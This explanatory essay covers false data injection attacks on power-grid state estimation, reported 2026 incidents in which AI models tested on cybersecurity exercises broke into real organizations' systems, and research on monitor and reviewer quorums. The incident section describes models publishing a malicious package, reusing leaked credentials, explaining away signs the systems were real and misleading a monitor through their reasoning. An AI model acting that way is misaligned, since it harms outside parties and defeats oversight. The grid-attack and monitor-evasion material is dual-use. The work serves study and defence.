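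Protecting the first few variables takes the most meters per variable. On a standard 57-bus test network with 80 meters, Bi and Zhang needed about 9 secured meters on average to protect a single variable, 18 to protect four, and 52 to protect 49. Protecting even one bus takes several meters because secured meters have to connect it, step by step, to the reference bus. After that, each further bus can often connect to the part of the network that is already secure.

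Phasor measurement units can shorten this chain because they measure the voltage angle at a bus directly. In a seven-bus example, Bi and Zhang protect a bus with one secured phasor unit and one secured flow meter. But the units are costly to install, and *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) treats the units themselves as targets for false data. An attacker who can alter a phasor unit's readings can forge them along with those of the other meters.

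### Could an attacker do this to a real grid?

The attacker needs to know *H* and either control the right meters or alter their readings before the software uses them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge in a longer version of their paper that both requirements are hard to meet. The layout of a grid changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in protected substations.

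In a simulated 300-bus network with 1,122 meters, changing the readings of 10 particular meters was usually enough to insert a chosen error into one state variable. An attacker with access to a random tenth of the meters, or fewer, had almost no chance of finding a change that would pass the error test. Liu, Ning and Reiter concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

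The attacker may not need to steal the grid model. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) describes how to learn it from recorded measurements. Collecting enough measurements can take several hours, according to *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022), which notes that the usual assumptions about the attacker may not be practical in real-time operation. The paper still assumes the strongest attacker because defenders cannot predict which kind they will face.

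Another doubt is that many real estimators use the nonlinear AC model, where a change calculated as *Hc* no longer cancels exactly. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) counts this nonlinearity as an advantage for the operator, but adds that an attacker who knows the estimated state can still avoid detection. Bi and Zhang think that would basically require all the real-time readings.

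In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tried the attack on real control-centre software running a virtual 27-bus network. They used only a simplified linear model to choose the false values, then edited the readings in the software's database. They targeted the reported flow on one line, which was nominally 260 megawatts (MW).

When Teixeira and colleagues changed only one meter reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, they could shift the estimated flow by 150 MW without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to reach a solution. The false estimate also raised the number of warnings about what would happen if equipment failed from 2 to 27. They note that those warnings could prompt an operator to take corrective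 action, but concede that an attacker with this much access could probably do something worse.

Damaging the grid takes much more than misleading the estimator. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on a synthetic 2,000-bus version of the Texas grid. They gave the attacker full knowledge of how the control centre makes its decisions. The grid followed the N−1 rule, which requires it to stay within its limits if any one component fails.

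None of the attacks overloaded anything in normal operation. They overloaded 8 of the 25 targeted lines and transformers, but only if another particular component also failed, and most of these overloads were under 10%. One attack required control of the meters in almost half of the system. An attacker who could also cause the extra failure could shut down several lines without needing false data.

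The false data still hid a danger. In one run, operators would have seen a grid that could survive any single failure, when one such failure would have pushed a line to about 112% of its limit. The spare capacity that the N−1 rule had left in the grid prevented immediate harm, even though nobody had detected the attack. The drawback of the rule is that operators run the grid more conservatively all the time.

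### Detection work in 2026

Recent work has mostly shifted to studying attackers who learn from past readings instead of obtaining the grid model. Xiao and Weng (2026) argue in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual tests have a built-in limit, including in AC models. The tests measure only how far a set of readings is from a physically possible set, so false readings close enough to a possible set will pass, however the attacker produced them.

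To show this, Xiao and Weng built the general form of the power-flow equations into a neural network and trained it on past readings, without giving it the model of the particular grid. They ran simulations on grids of 14 to 200 buses, with load variations taken from real consumption data. They conclude that operators need defences other than consistency tests.

Other researchers look for traces that these learned forgeries leave. Around any closed loop of lines, the differences in voltage angle must add up to zero, and a neural network trained only on readings may not reproduce this accurately. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) adds these loop constraints to a detector. In simulations on networks of 14 to 118 buses with realistic noise, the detector separated normal from attacked readings better than purely data-driven methods did.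 In the DC model, which the paper uses, a perfect change of the form *Hc* would also satisfy the loop constraints, because it corresponds to a state the grid could really be in.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that some forged readings agree with one another too well. A neural network trained to reproduce past readings learns their predictable part and tends to smooth away the random errors of real meters. This makes the residual unusually small, but the usual test raises an alarm only when the residual is large.

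They propose raising an alarm in both cases. This needs no new equipment or examples of attacks, only normal readings to set the two thresholds. In AC simulations on 14-bus and 118-bus networks, the two-sided test detected up to 99% of the forgeries made by three such methods, while the ordinary test detected at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate.

The readings of 15, 15 and 30 in the small example would fail a two-sided test if the meters normally had noticeable errors. But the original attack adds its false change to genuine readings and so keeps their errors. If the meters showed 10.3, 9.8 and 20.1, the attacker would report 15.3, 14.8 and 30.1, and the residuals would be the same size as before. Liu, Wu and Liu also leave out attackers who adapt to the new test, such as by adding random noise to the forged readings.

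## False beliefs about the test environment: the 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

In the power-grid studies, an attacker supplied the false readings, but the people who run a test can also supply a false premise by accident. In 2026, Anthropic told several of its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems while trying to solve their exercises.

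Anthropic examined four such cases in a September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The cases involved seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Every run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers use these exercises to learn how well a model can hack, so they switch off the filters that block hacking in released products.

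### What the set-up told the models

The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it could attack. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew the internet connection was open. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two but does not explain who misunderstood what.

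Other faults made the models more likely to use the open connection. Irregular had given one fictional target company almost the same name as a real one. In another exercise, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized this and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software. During the same run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into an unrelated party's system.

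| Model | What its reasoning stated about the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The company was real but part of the exercise | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
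| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | It stopped its attack |

### Signs that the internet was real

Anthropic considered the case of Mythos 5 the most serious. The model planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company's machines to install it. When it ran into PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then acknowledged that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, the model did not recognize the genuine authorities that certified its connections, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as proof that someone had staged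 them.

Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that test new packages. Mythos 5 treated the systems as scripted actors in the exercise. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's database.

To test whether the signs were too subtle, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the outputs to be probably from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion at only 1% of its steps. Mythos 5 had plenty of sound evidence that the systems were real but explained it away, unlike the monitor in the forged invoice case, which could see only evidence that agreed with the lie.

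Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and edited the evidence. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped publishing by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated way to publish.

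The internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) investigating whether it was on the real internet. Genuine security certificates suggested that it was, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model decided that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Much later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic initially found this encouraging, but when it replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

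Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It recognized that it had reached a real company's website but assumed it had permission to attack because the site was reachable and had the right name. In replays, adding a registration record for a years-old business made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

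### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

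That search covered about 141,000 runs but missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found the batch, and with it the Opus 4.6 case from January, in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million this first pass selected. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

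PyPI's own security systems were one check that worked at the time, removing the malicious package within an hour. Their inputs did not include the claim that they were part of a simulation, so they assessed the package as they would any other. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) reports that an outsider also identified the package independently.

### Did the false premise reach the checks?

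Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test environments had no internet connection, and the prompt passed that belief on to the models. People who believe this have little reason to watch for traffic leaving the test.

But this does not establish that a check reviewed and approved the models' actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not say whether any monitor or reviewer examined these seven runs during or soon after the tests, or what such a monitor had been told to expect. The accounts are at least as consistent with there having been no check as with a check having been misled.

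A later experiment gives much stronger evidence that the premise could mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a newer monitoring system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The agent's reasoning was a shared input, like the hijacked payment agent's justification.

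Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help, though. The same system would have caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or results, perhaps because they did not make the harm obvious. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might cover both cases, but it would take more computing and probably produce more false alarms.

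A monitor's instructions can also contain the false premise. Anthropic tested the classifier that Claude Code, its coding agent, uses to block dangerous actions. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this may be because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. The filters on released models would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but they would also have blocked nearly every legitimate exercise, usually before the model had done anything.

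### How much blame the set-up deserves

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By September, it had changed its mind and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

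In the four cases, it found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Tools for examining a model's internal state gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive.

Some commentators put more weight on the test set-up. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, described OpenAI's breach as mainly a failure of containment, and later drew the same lessons from Anthropic's July disclosure in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a similar account of the September findings, in which the environment accidentally misled the models and they believed it.

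A good deal of evidence supports this view. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one has usually been right. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

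The comparison between models counts against it. Starting from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic had nine models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time, with the same false prompt and the same evidence. (A single step in the middle of another model's run is a limited test, and Opus 5 did badly when placed in the research model's run.)

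Mythos 5 also behaved badly in a capture-the-flag test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. It used fake identities to submit malicious code (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026), so the finding of no concealment does not extend to this case.

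The open connection let all the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 continued after so many signs that the systems were real. The model's training may be part of the reason. Anthropic had left out some exercises that teach models to accept failure, partly because employees found the version without them more usable, and it now considers that a mistake. The set-up is more to blame in the Opus 4.6 case, where the model repeatedly tried to stop and could not.

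### The same supplier at Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark, had broken into another company's systems. In a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model access to the internet. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and thought it did not need to disclose it. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

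Irregular argued in August, before Google's confirmation, that the incidents already public shared an underlying cause and came from a single evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. Either way, this was a common-cause failure, because three competing developers had relied on one supplier to isolate their tests from the internet.

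Much less is public about what Muse Spark and Gemini had been told, or how they interpreted what they found. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, called Meta's statement brief and vague. The two cases support the finding that the test environments were badly sealed, but they cannot show whether these models also explained away evidence that their targets were real.

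### Remedies that test the connection itself

Most of the public detail about remedies comes from Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules set out in its August post. By default, the test environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

An engineer who checks for internet access by rereading the configuration may repeat the original misunderstanding, whereas a program that tries to contact an outside server tests the connection directly. The program would have to run from every machine the model might control. In the research model's case, the route to the internet ran through the target machines, so a program run only from the model's own machine could have missed it.

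Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. The rehearsal can reveal weaknesses in the inner environment, but because it takes place without internet access, it can't show whether somebody has left an internet connection open in the real test.

Measuring outbound traffic during the test is a more direct check. A device at the edge of the network can record where data goes, whatever is written in the prompt, the configuration file or the model's reasoning, so its record is independent evidence, like the turning trim wheels in the 737 MAX. If the test is meant to be sealed, a fixed rule can end it as soon as data goes anywhere except to the model's own service. Anthropic asks testers to monitor network activity live, along with the model's reasoning and actions, and has built a classifier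 that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access before they take effect. A classifier that reads the model's reasoning could still be misled by it, so the traffic rule should be able to end the test whether or not the classifier flags a problem.

This rule is harder to apply when a test needs the internet. Testers then have to list permitted destinations, and a model can still misuse one of them. Anthropic plans to work with outside testers on each such evaluation to check whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the agreed scope.

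Another change makes the premise matter less, without testing it. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, whereas the old statement would be false. But the instruction is weak protection on its own. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, and these runs lasted for hours.

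Training can make a model respond better to signs that its target is real. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to predict from these runs what they would do on the real internet.

Irregular proposes to recheck its environments continuously and to expand manual review of models' actions. Woodward points out that continuous rechecking directly addresses the name collision only if the real company's domain became relevant after Irregular had designed the exercise. Irregular has described the collision both as a human oversight and as something its initial review missed, and has not said clearly when the domain came into use. A letter about the Meta incident from the Office of Senator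 Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, which would take some of these decisions away from developers and their suppliers.

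## Several reviewers, one stale metric: approving a database deletion

An operator who does not trust a single check can have several reviewers vote on each action. The vote adds little protection if the reviewers all read the same faulty metric, as in an example from *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* by He and Yu. An AI agent proposes deleting a read replica, a copy of a database that answers queries to reduce the load on the main copy. The deletion is safe only if the replica has no running queries and is less than five seconds behind the main copy. Three queries are running, but CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, reports none.

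Reviewers who read only that metric can all approve the deletion without making a reasoning error. Two other sources show that the replica is in use. A log of network traffic shows clients connected to it, and the status report from InnoDB, the database's storage engine, shows active transactions. If one reviewer reads CloudWatch, another the traffic log and a third the InnoDB report, two of the three have good reason to reject the deletion.

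He and Yu's earlier designs did not separate the evidence in this way. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposed a panel of models from different families, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Every reviewer read a record of observations and tool results that the proposing agent had compiled, along with a read-only view of the system's state. He and Yu already listed stale or tampered metrics as a way to get a false approval.

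A month later, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) required all reviewers to receive an identical evidence package, and did not count votes based on different packages towards the same approval. This stops an agent from winning votes by showing each reviewer something different, but it also makes the package a shared input. By September, He and Yu wanted reviewers to judge the same action from different evidence.

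### Counting upstream faults

He and Yu measure a panel's weakness by counting faults. They begin with a list of things that could go wrong upstream, such as a stale metric, a corrupted document or a broken tool. For each fault *c*, D(c) is the set of reviewers whose evidence the fault can reach. The list also includes one private fault for each reviewer, a mistake of their own that reaches nobody else. If an action needs *m* approvals, the count is

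κ = min { |C| : |D(C)| ≥ m }

Here *C* is a set of faults, |C| is the number of faults in it, and D(C) is the set of reviewers that at least one of those faults can reach. So κ is the smallest number of upstream faults that together reach enough reviewers to authorize the action.

Suppose that five reviewers vote on the deletion and any three approvals authorize it. Three reviewers read CloudWatch, the fourth reads the traffic log and the fifth reads the InnoDB report. The stale CloudWatch metric can mislead enough reviewers to authorize the deletion, so κ is 1 despite the five votes. If one of the three switches to a separate source, the metric misleads only two reviewers and a second fault has to mislead another, so κ is 2. With five separate sources κ is 3, which is the maximum because three reviewers can always each make a mistake of their own.

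A fault that reaches a reviewer does not necessarily mislead them, because they might notice that a busy replica has suddenly dropped to zero queries. He and Yu therefore treat κ as a cautious estimate and prove that an unsafe approval needs at least κ faults. The proof assumes that every mistaken approval can be traced to a fault on the list and that the map *D* omits no real connection. An operator would find both assumptions hard to guarantee.

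The count also covers only one kind of error. Zanolini notes that it corresponds to the safety half of an older rule from distributed computing. The other half is about how many faults it takes to block an action that should go ahead.

### Why more reviewers do not raise the count

A panel of any size can have a κ of 1. If a thousand reviewers all read the same feed, a fault in the feed reaches all of them, including any group large enough to authorize the action. A large panel can still be strong, but its size alone doesn't guarantee that.

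Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase κ, because any set of faults that could reach *m* of the original reviewers can still reach them. It may even lower κ. For example, if three reviewers use three separate sources and all must approve, κ is 3. If two more reviewers join who both read the first reviewer's source, and only three approvals are still required, one fault in that source reaches three reviewers and κ drops to 1.

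Raising the approval threshold can help. In the 3-of-5 example with three CloudWatch readers, requiring four approvals raises κ from 1 to 2. But two mistaken rejections can then block a correct deletion, where three were needed before. Alternatively, some of the CloudWatch readers could rely on different evidence, which keeps the threshold at three but requires another usable source.

Discovering a hidden common ancestor can only lower κ or leave it unchanged. He and Yu describe two reviewers whose separate interfaces read the same database. If both must approve and the list of faults contains only interface failures, κ is 2. Adding a database fault, which reaches both reviewers, lowers κ to 1. The panel was equally weak before the discovery, but the operator's list had omitted this fault.

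Every value of κ therefore depends on how far upstream the operator has looked for faults. In the deletion example, CloudWatch and the traffic log both come from Amazon's cloud. If the operator's list of faults included one at Amazon that could corrupt both, a 2-of-3 panel using those two sources and the InnoDB report would have a κ of 1 instead of 2. Every list has to stop somewhere, and He and Yu ask operators to state where.

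### What the covariance formula separates

Reviewers can also make the same mistake when their evidence is sound, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. He and Yu use a standard formula to separate those errors from the ones a common cause produces. Let F₁ be 1 if the first reviewer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and define F₂ in the same way for the second. Let *Z* be 1 if the shared metric is stale and 0 if it is sound. Then

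Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z])

The covariance on the left is positive if the reviewers are wrong together more often than they would be by chance. The first term on the right measures how much their errors still coincide once we know whether the metric is stale, for instance because both run on a model that misreads the same phrase. The second, the common-cause term, is positive when a stale metric raises both reviewers' error rates, even if they have nothing else in common.

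For example, suppose the metric is stale 1 time in 100, and each of two reviewers is wrong 90% of the time when it is stale and 2% of the time when it is sound. Once we know whether the metric is stale, their errors are independent, so the first term is zero. The common-cause term is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.90 − 0.02)², or about 0.0077. Each reviewer is wrong about 2.9% of the time overall. If their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong about 1 time in 1,200, but because they share the metric, both are wrong about 1 time in 118.

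Using different models mainly reduces the first term. Reducing the second, the common-cause term, requires different evidence or a more reliable metric. The distinction also matters for anyone who measures correlation from past cases, which is how reviewers are selected in the June design. If the shared metric was sound in all of those cases, the common-cause term would not show up in the data.

### A simulation with programmed reviewers

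He and Yu simulated panels of three reviewers voting on unsafe actions after a fault in the evidence. The simulation used no language models. It activated one fault, then gave each reviewer the fault reached a set probability of making a mistake.

| Reviewers and evidence | Unsafe approvals, 2 of 3 needed | Unsafe approvals, all 3 needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
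| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

For the panels with shared evidence, κ is 1 whether two approvals are needed or all three. With separate evidence, κ equals the number of approvals needed, so it is 2 or 3.

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of these figures. If each reviewer is misled with probability *p*, at least two of three are misled with probability 3p² − 2p³. The simulated reviewers were misled roughly 90% of the time, so the formula gives 97.2%. With separate evidence, the fault misleads only one reviewer, so at least one of the other two has to make an unrelated mistake. He and Yu's calculated rates imply that a reviewer with sound evidence was wrong about 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of two such reviewers is wrong is about 8%, and multiplying by 0.9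 gives about 7%.

The simulation is thus a check that the program does what the formulas predict, as He and Yu say. It can't show that using different models is useless, because they left out any fault that affects a whole model family from this comparison. With such a fault, three copies of the same model would have had a κ of 1 even with separate evidence. The finding that model variety made almost no difference therefore followed from the set-up.

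Another assumption probably makes the shared-evidence panels look better than they should under the unanimous rule. Each simulated reviewer had an independent chance of avoiding the mistake, so one often stopped an unsafe action by luck. Three copies of one model that read the same false zero may be more likely to make the same judgement, and requiring all three to approve would then help less.

When reviewers shared the same evidence, larger panels did slightly worse. A single reviewer approved 96% of the unsafe actions, a panel of three approved 99.6%, and panels of five and seven approved all of them. Each panel decided by majority vote, and when every member is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is wrong more often than a single member.

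Separate evidence also made faults easier to notice. Reviewers disagreed in about 91% of the faulted trials, compared with 26% when they shared evidence, so an operator who investigated split votes would often find the fault. Also requiring a unanimous vote nearly eliminated unsafe approvals, but it blocked about 12% of safe actions, compared with roughly 1% under the 2-of-3 rule.

### A benchmark still waiting for results

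He and Yu specified a benchmark of 120 tasks to find out how real models behave, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. One task is the database deletion, and others concern network security rules, software rollbacks, access rights and compliance with company policy. In one group, the summary of an access request cites an emergency incident that does not exist.

Each task comes with three evidence packages. In the unsafe tasks, the first package is false and the other two are accurate, and either accurate package is enough to reach the right answer. Reviewers see the proposed action and their own package, but not each other's evidence or votes. The protocol calls for the four arrangements in the table above, with five repetitions of each task.

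He and Yu report no results from live models on these tasks, and nobody appears to have published any by early December 2026. A September post on Daniel Vaughan's Codex blog presents the simulated percentages as if they came from the benchmark. It also gives 0.1% as the 2-of-3 result for three models with separate evidence, but that is the figure for unanimous approval.

The missing results could differ from the simulation in either direction. A model might be suspicious of a metric of exactly zero, or a model reading the traffic log might dismiss the connections as routine health checks. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) found that models judging corrupted tool outputs tended to rely on how many tools agreed. Letting one model read every source may therefore fail if most of those sources share a faulty feed. Zanolini has since tested real monitors with shared and separate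 sources, though on payments instead of infrastructure.

In November, He and Yu (2026) did report runs with live models in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, but with a different design. A fixed program accepts a change only if the models can derive the need for it from signed readings, using rules that the operator wrote in advance. The program counts physically separate sources rather than models, so five models that read one source count as one. A single model that builds complete arguments from three sources counts as three.

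### A gate that traces the evidence

In the September paper, He and Yu also propose an admission gate called the Dependency-Aware Quorum Controller, a program that decides whether a vote to approve is good enough to act on. The operator sets a minimum value for κ. The gate works in two stages.

Before the review, it picks reviewers whose planned sources are separate enough to reach the minimum, while trying to keep cost and delay down. After the vote, it works out where each reviewer's evidence actually came from. The second stage is necessary because a reviewer may not end up using its planned sources. For instance, its query to the traffic log might time out, and the software might silently fall back on the CloudWatch metric.

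If the panel rejects the action, the gate stops it without examining the evidence. If the panel approves, the gate reads the logs of what each reviewer retrieved, traces every item back to its upstream sources and calculates κ. The action goes ahead only if κ reaches the minimum. Calculating κ exactly can become very slow as panels and lists of faults grow, but it is manageable for a panel of three or five.

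In the deletion example, suppose that all three reviewers read CloudWatch and approve. The gate requires κ to be at least 2, but here κ is 1, so it refuses. The gate does not test whether the metric is wrong, so it would also have refused if the replica had really been idle. The operator then has to change the reviewers, the evidence or the voting rule, and hold a new vote. If two reviewers now read the traffic log and the InnoDB report and judge them correctly, the panel rejects the deletion by two votes to one.

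Separate evidence costs money and takes time. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example with three ways of measuring how far a replica is behind. Two cost 1 cent each and take under half a second, but both get their figures from the same stalled relay, so together they have a κ of 1. A direct query to the database costs 10 cents and takes two seconds. The cheapest acceptable pair therefore costs 11 cents instead of 2.

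Evidence can also go out of date while the gate waits for slower checks. In the same paper, a measurement of the replica's delay is valid for five seconds, but confirming that a failed main database has been cut off takes six. If the delay is measured first, the measurement expires before the slow check finishes. He and Yu's scheduler starts the slow check early and measures the delay last. In simulations, it produced usable evidence for 1,075 of 1,200 proposed actions, compared with 647 for a scheduler that worked forward in order.

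Strict demands for evidence can also stop useful work. The November paper describes an early pilot with five models and 40 incidents. A strict verifier let no unsafe action through, but it also blocked all 19 needed repairs and discarded 140 of the 284 arguments the models submitted. In response, He and Yu let models correct badly formed submissions and had the program run read-only tests when the evidence was ambiguous.

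### When the provenance is missing or false

The gate can calculate κ only from the connections it knows about. If nobody has recorded that two interfaces read the same database, it will calculate 2 when the true value is 1, and may approve an action based on a single faulty database record. The result about hidden ancestors implies that unrecorded connections can only make κ look higher than it is, which makes the gate more likely to approve actions it should block.

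He and Yu have the gate treat unknown connections as shared. That works when a gap is visible, such as when a reviewer's evidence has no stated origin, because the gate would then probably refuse the deletion. But a record can omit a shared source and still look complete. A log that traces one reviewer to the first interface and another to the second has no visible gap, even though it leaves out the database behind both.

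False provenance is worse, because an attacker can use it to make one source look like several. Someone who controls a single feed could pass its figures through two services and label them as separate measurements. A hijacked agent that writes its own provenance log could do the same. He and Yu recommend attestation, in which each source signs its data so that others can verify where it came from. But they concede in the November paper that a signature cannot make a reading true. A misconfigured sensor will sign wrong values too, and a service that relays someone else's figures can put a valid signature on them.

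The map that assigns each source to a physical system also has to be right. The November design signs this map and assumes it is accurate. If a company's engineers keep moving services between systems, an old map's signature could stay valid long after two sources it lists as separate had started to share a server. This provenance record is then itself a shared input, because one error in it can undermine the gate's decision for every panel that uses those sources.

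An operator can test part of the map without relying on the record by freezing one feed in a test environment and seeing which reviewers' readings stop changing. If the traffic log freezes along with the CloudWatch metric, the two have a common source, even if the documentation lists separate ones. The test will miss connections that operate only in unusual conditions, such as a backup feed that takes over during an outage, unless the operator creates those conditions too.

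## Which monitors are fooled together: an experiment on payment approval

The simulated reviewers in He and Yu's study made mistakes at preset rates, so the simulation could not show how real models react to a forged invoice or a manipulative note. Zanolini measured this with language models that approve or reject payments to suppliers. Attacks that got fraudulent payments approved fooled quite different groups of monitors than attacks that blocked correct payments, which affects how a company should combine the monitors' verdicts.

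### Twelve monitors and three sources

In each test, an agent proposes a payment and attaches a written justification. The user's request names the supplier but not the account or the amount, so a monitor has to look them up. The invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal each contain both. Zanolini paired each of these three sources with each of four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) to make twelve monitors. Every monitor reads the request, the proposed payment, the justification and its one source.

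Each attack was meant to get either a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked. Some attacks forged the account or amount in one source, and some planted a note in one source. Others put a note in the justification, which all twelve monitors would read, and some of these also attacked a source. A fifth small model, OLMo 3 7B, rewrote many of the notes for 30 to 60 rounds each, keeping the version of each note that worked best on a set of practice payments. Zanolini then tried every attack on new payments. A monitor counted as fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of those payments.

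Zanolini pre-registered the study by fixing the hypotheses and their pass/fail criteria before querying any model. The pilot had 2,200 items, each a payment with one attack or none. Zanolini also set a criterion in advance for whether to go ahead with a larger study under the same plan.

The pilot failed that criterion. The plan called for a single list of every group of monitors that an attack fooled, and two groups on the list together contained all twelve monitors. According to the theory behind the plan, this meant that no approval rule could be both safe and usable. But Zanolini examined the groups and found that the list mixed two kinds of failure that need separate treatment.

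Because that explanation came after seeing the data, Zanolini turned it into a new set of predictions, fixed them in advance, and ran a confirmation study with 6,560 items, using new payments, new notes and a stronger attacker. The new plan also specified which claims the paper could make under each outcome.

After a trial without attacks, Zanolini changed the original plan and told the monitors to compare the payment with their source field by field. In that trial, Llama had approved several obvious frauds, and Ministral had rejected correct payments because the fictional account numbers looked invalid. With the new instructions, no monitor approved any of 20 obvious frauds, and none rejected more than 3 of 20 correct payments. Zanolini concedes that the change may be why persuasion so rarely got a fraud approved.

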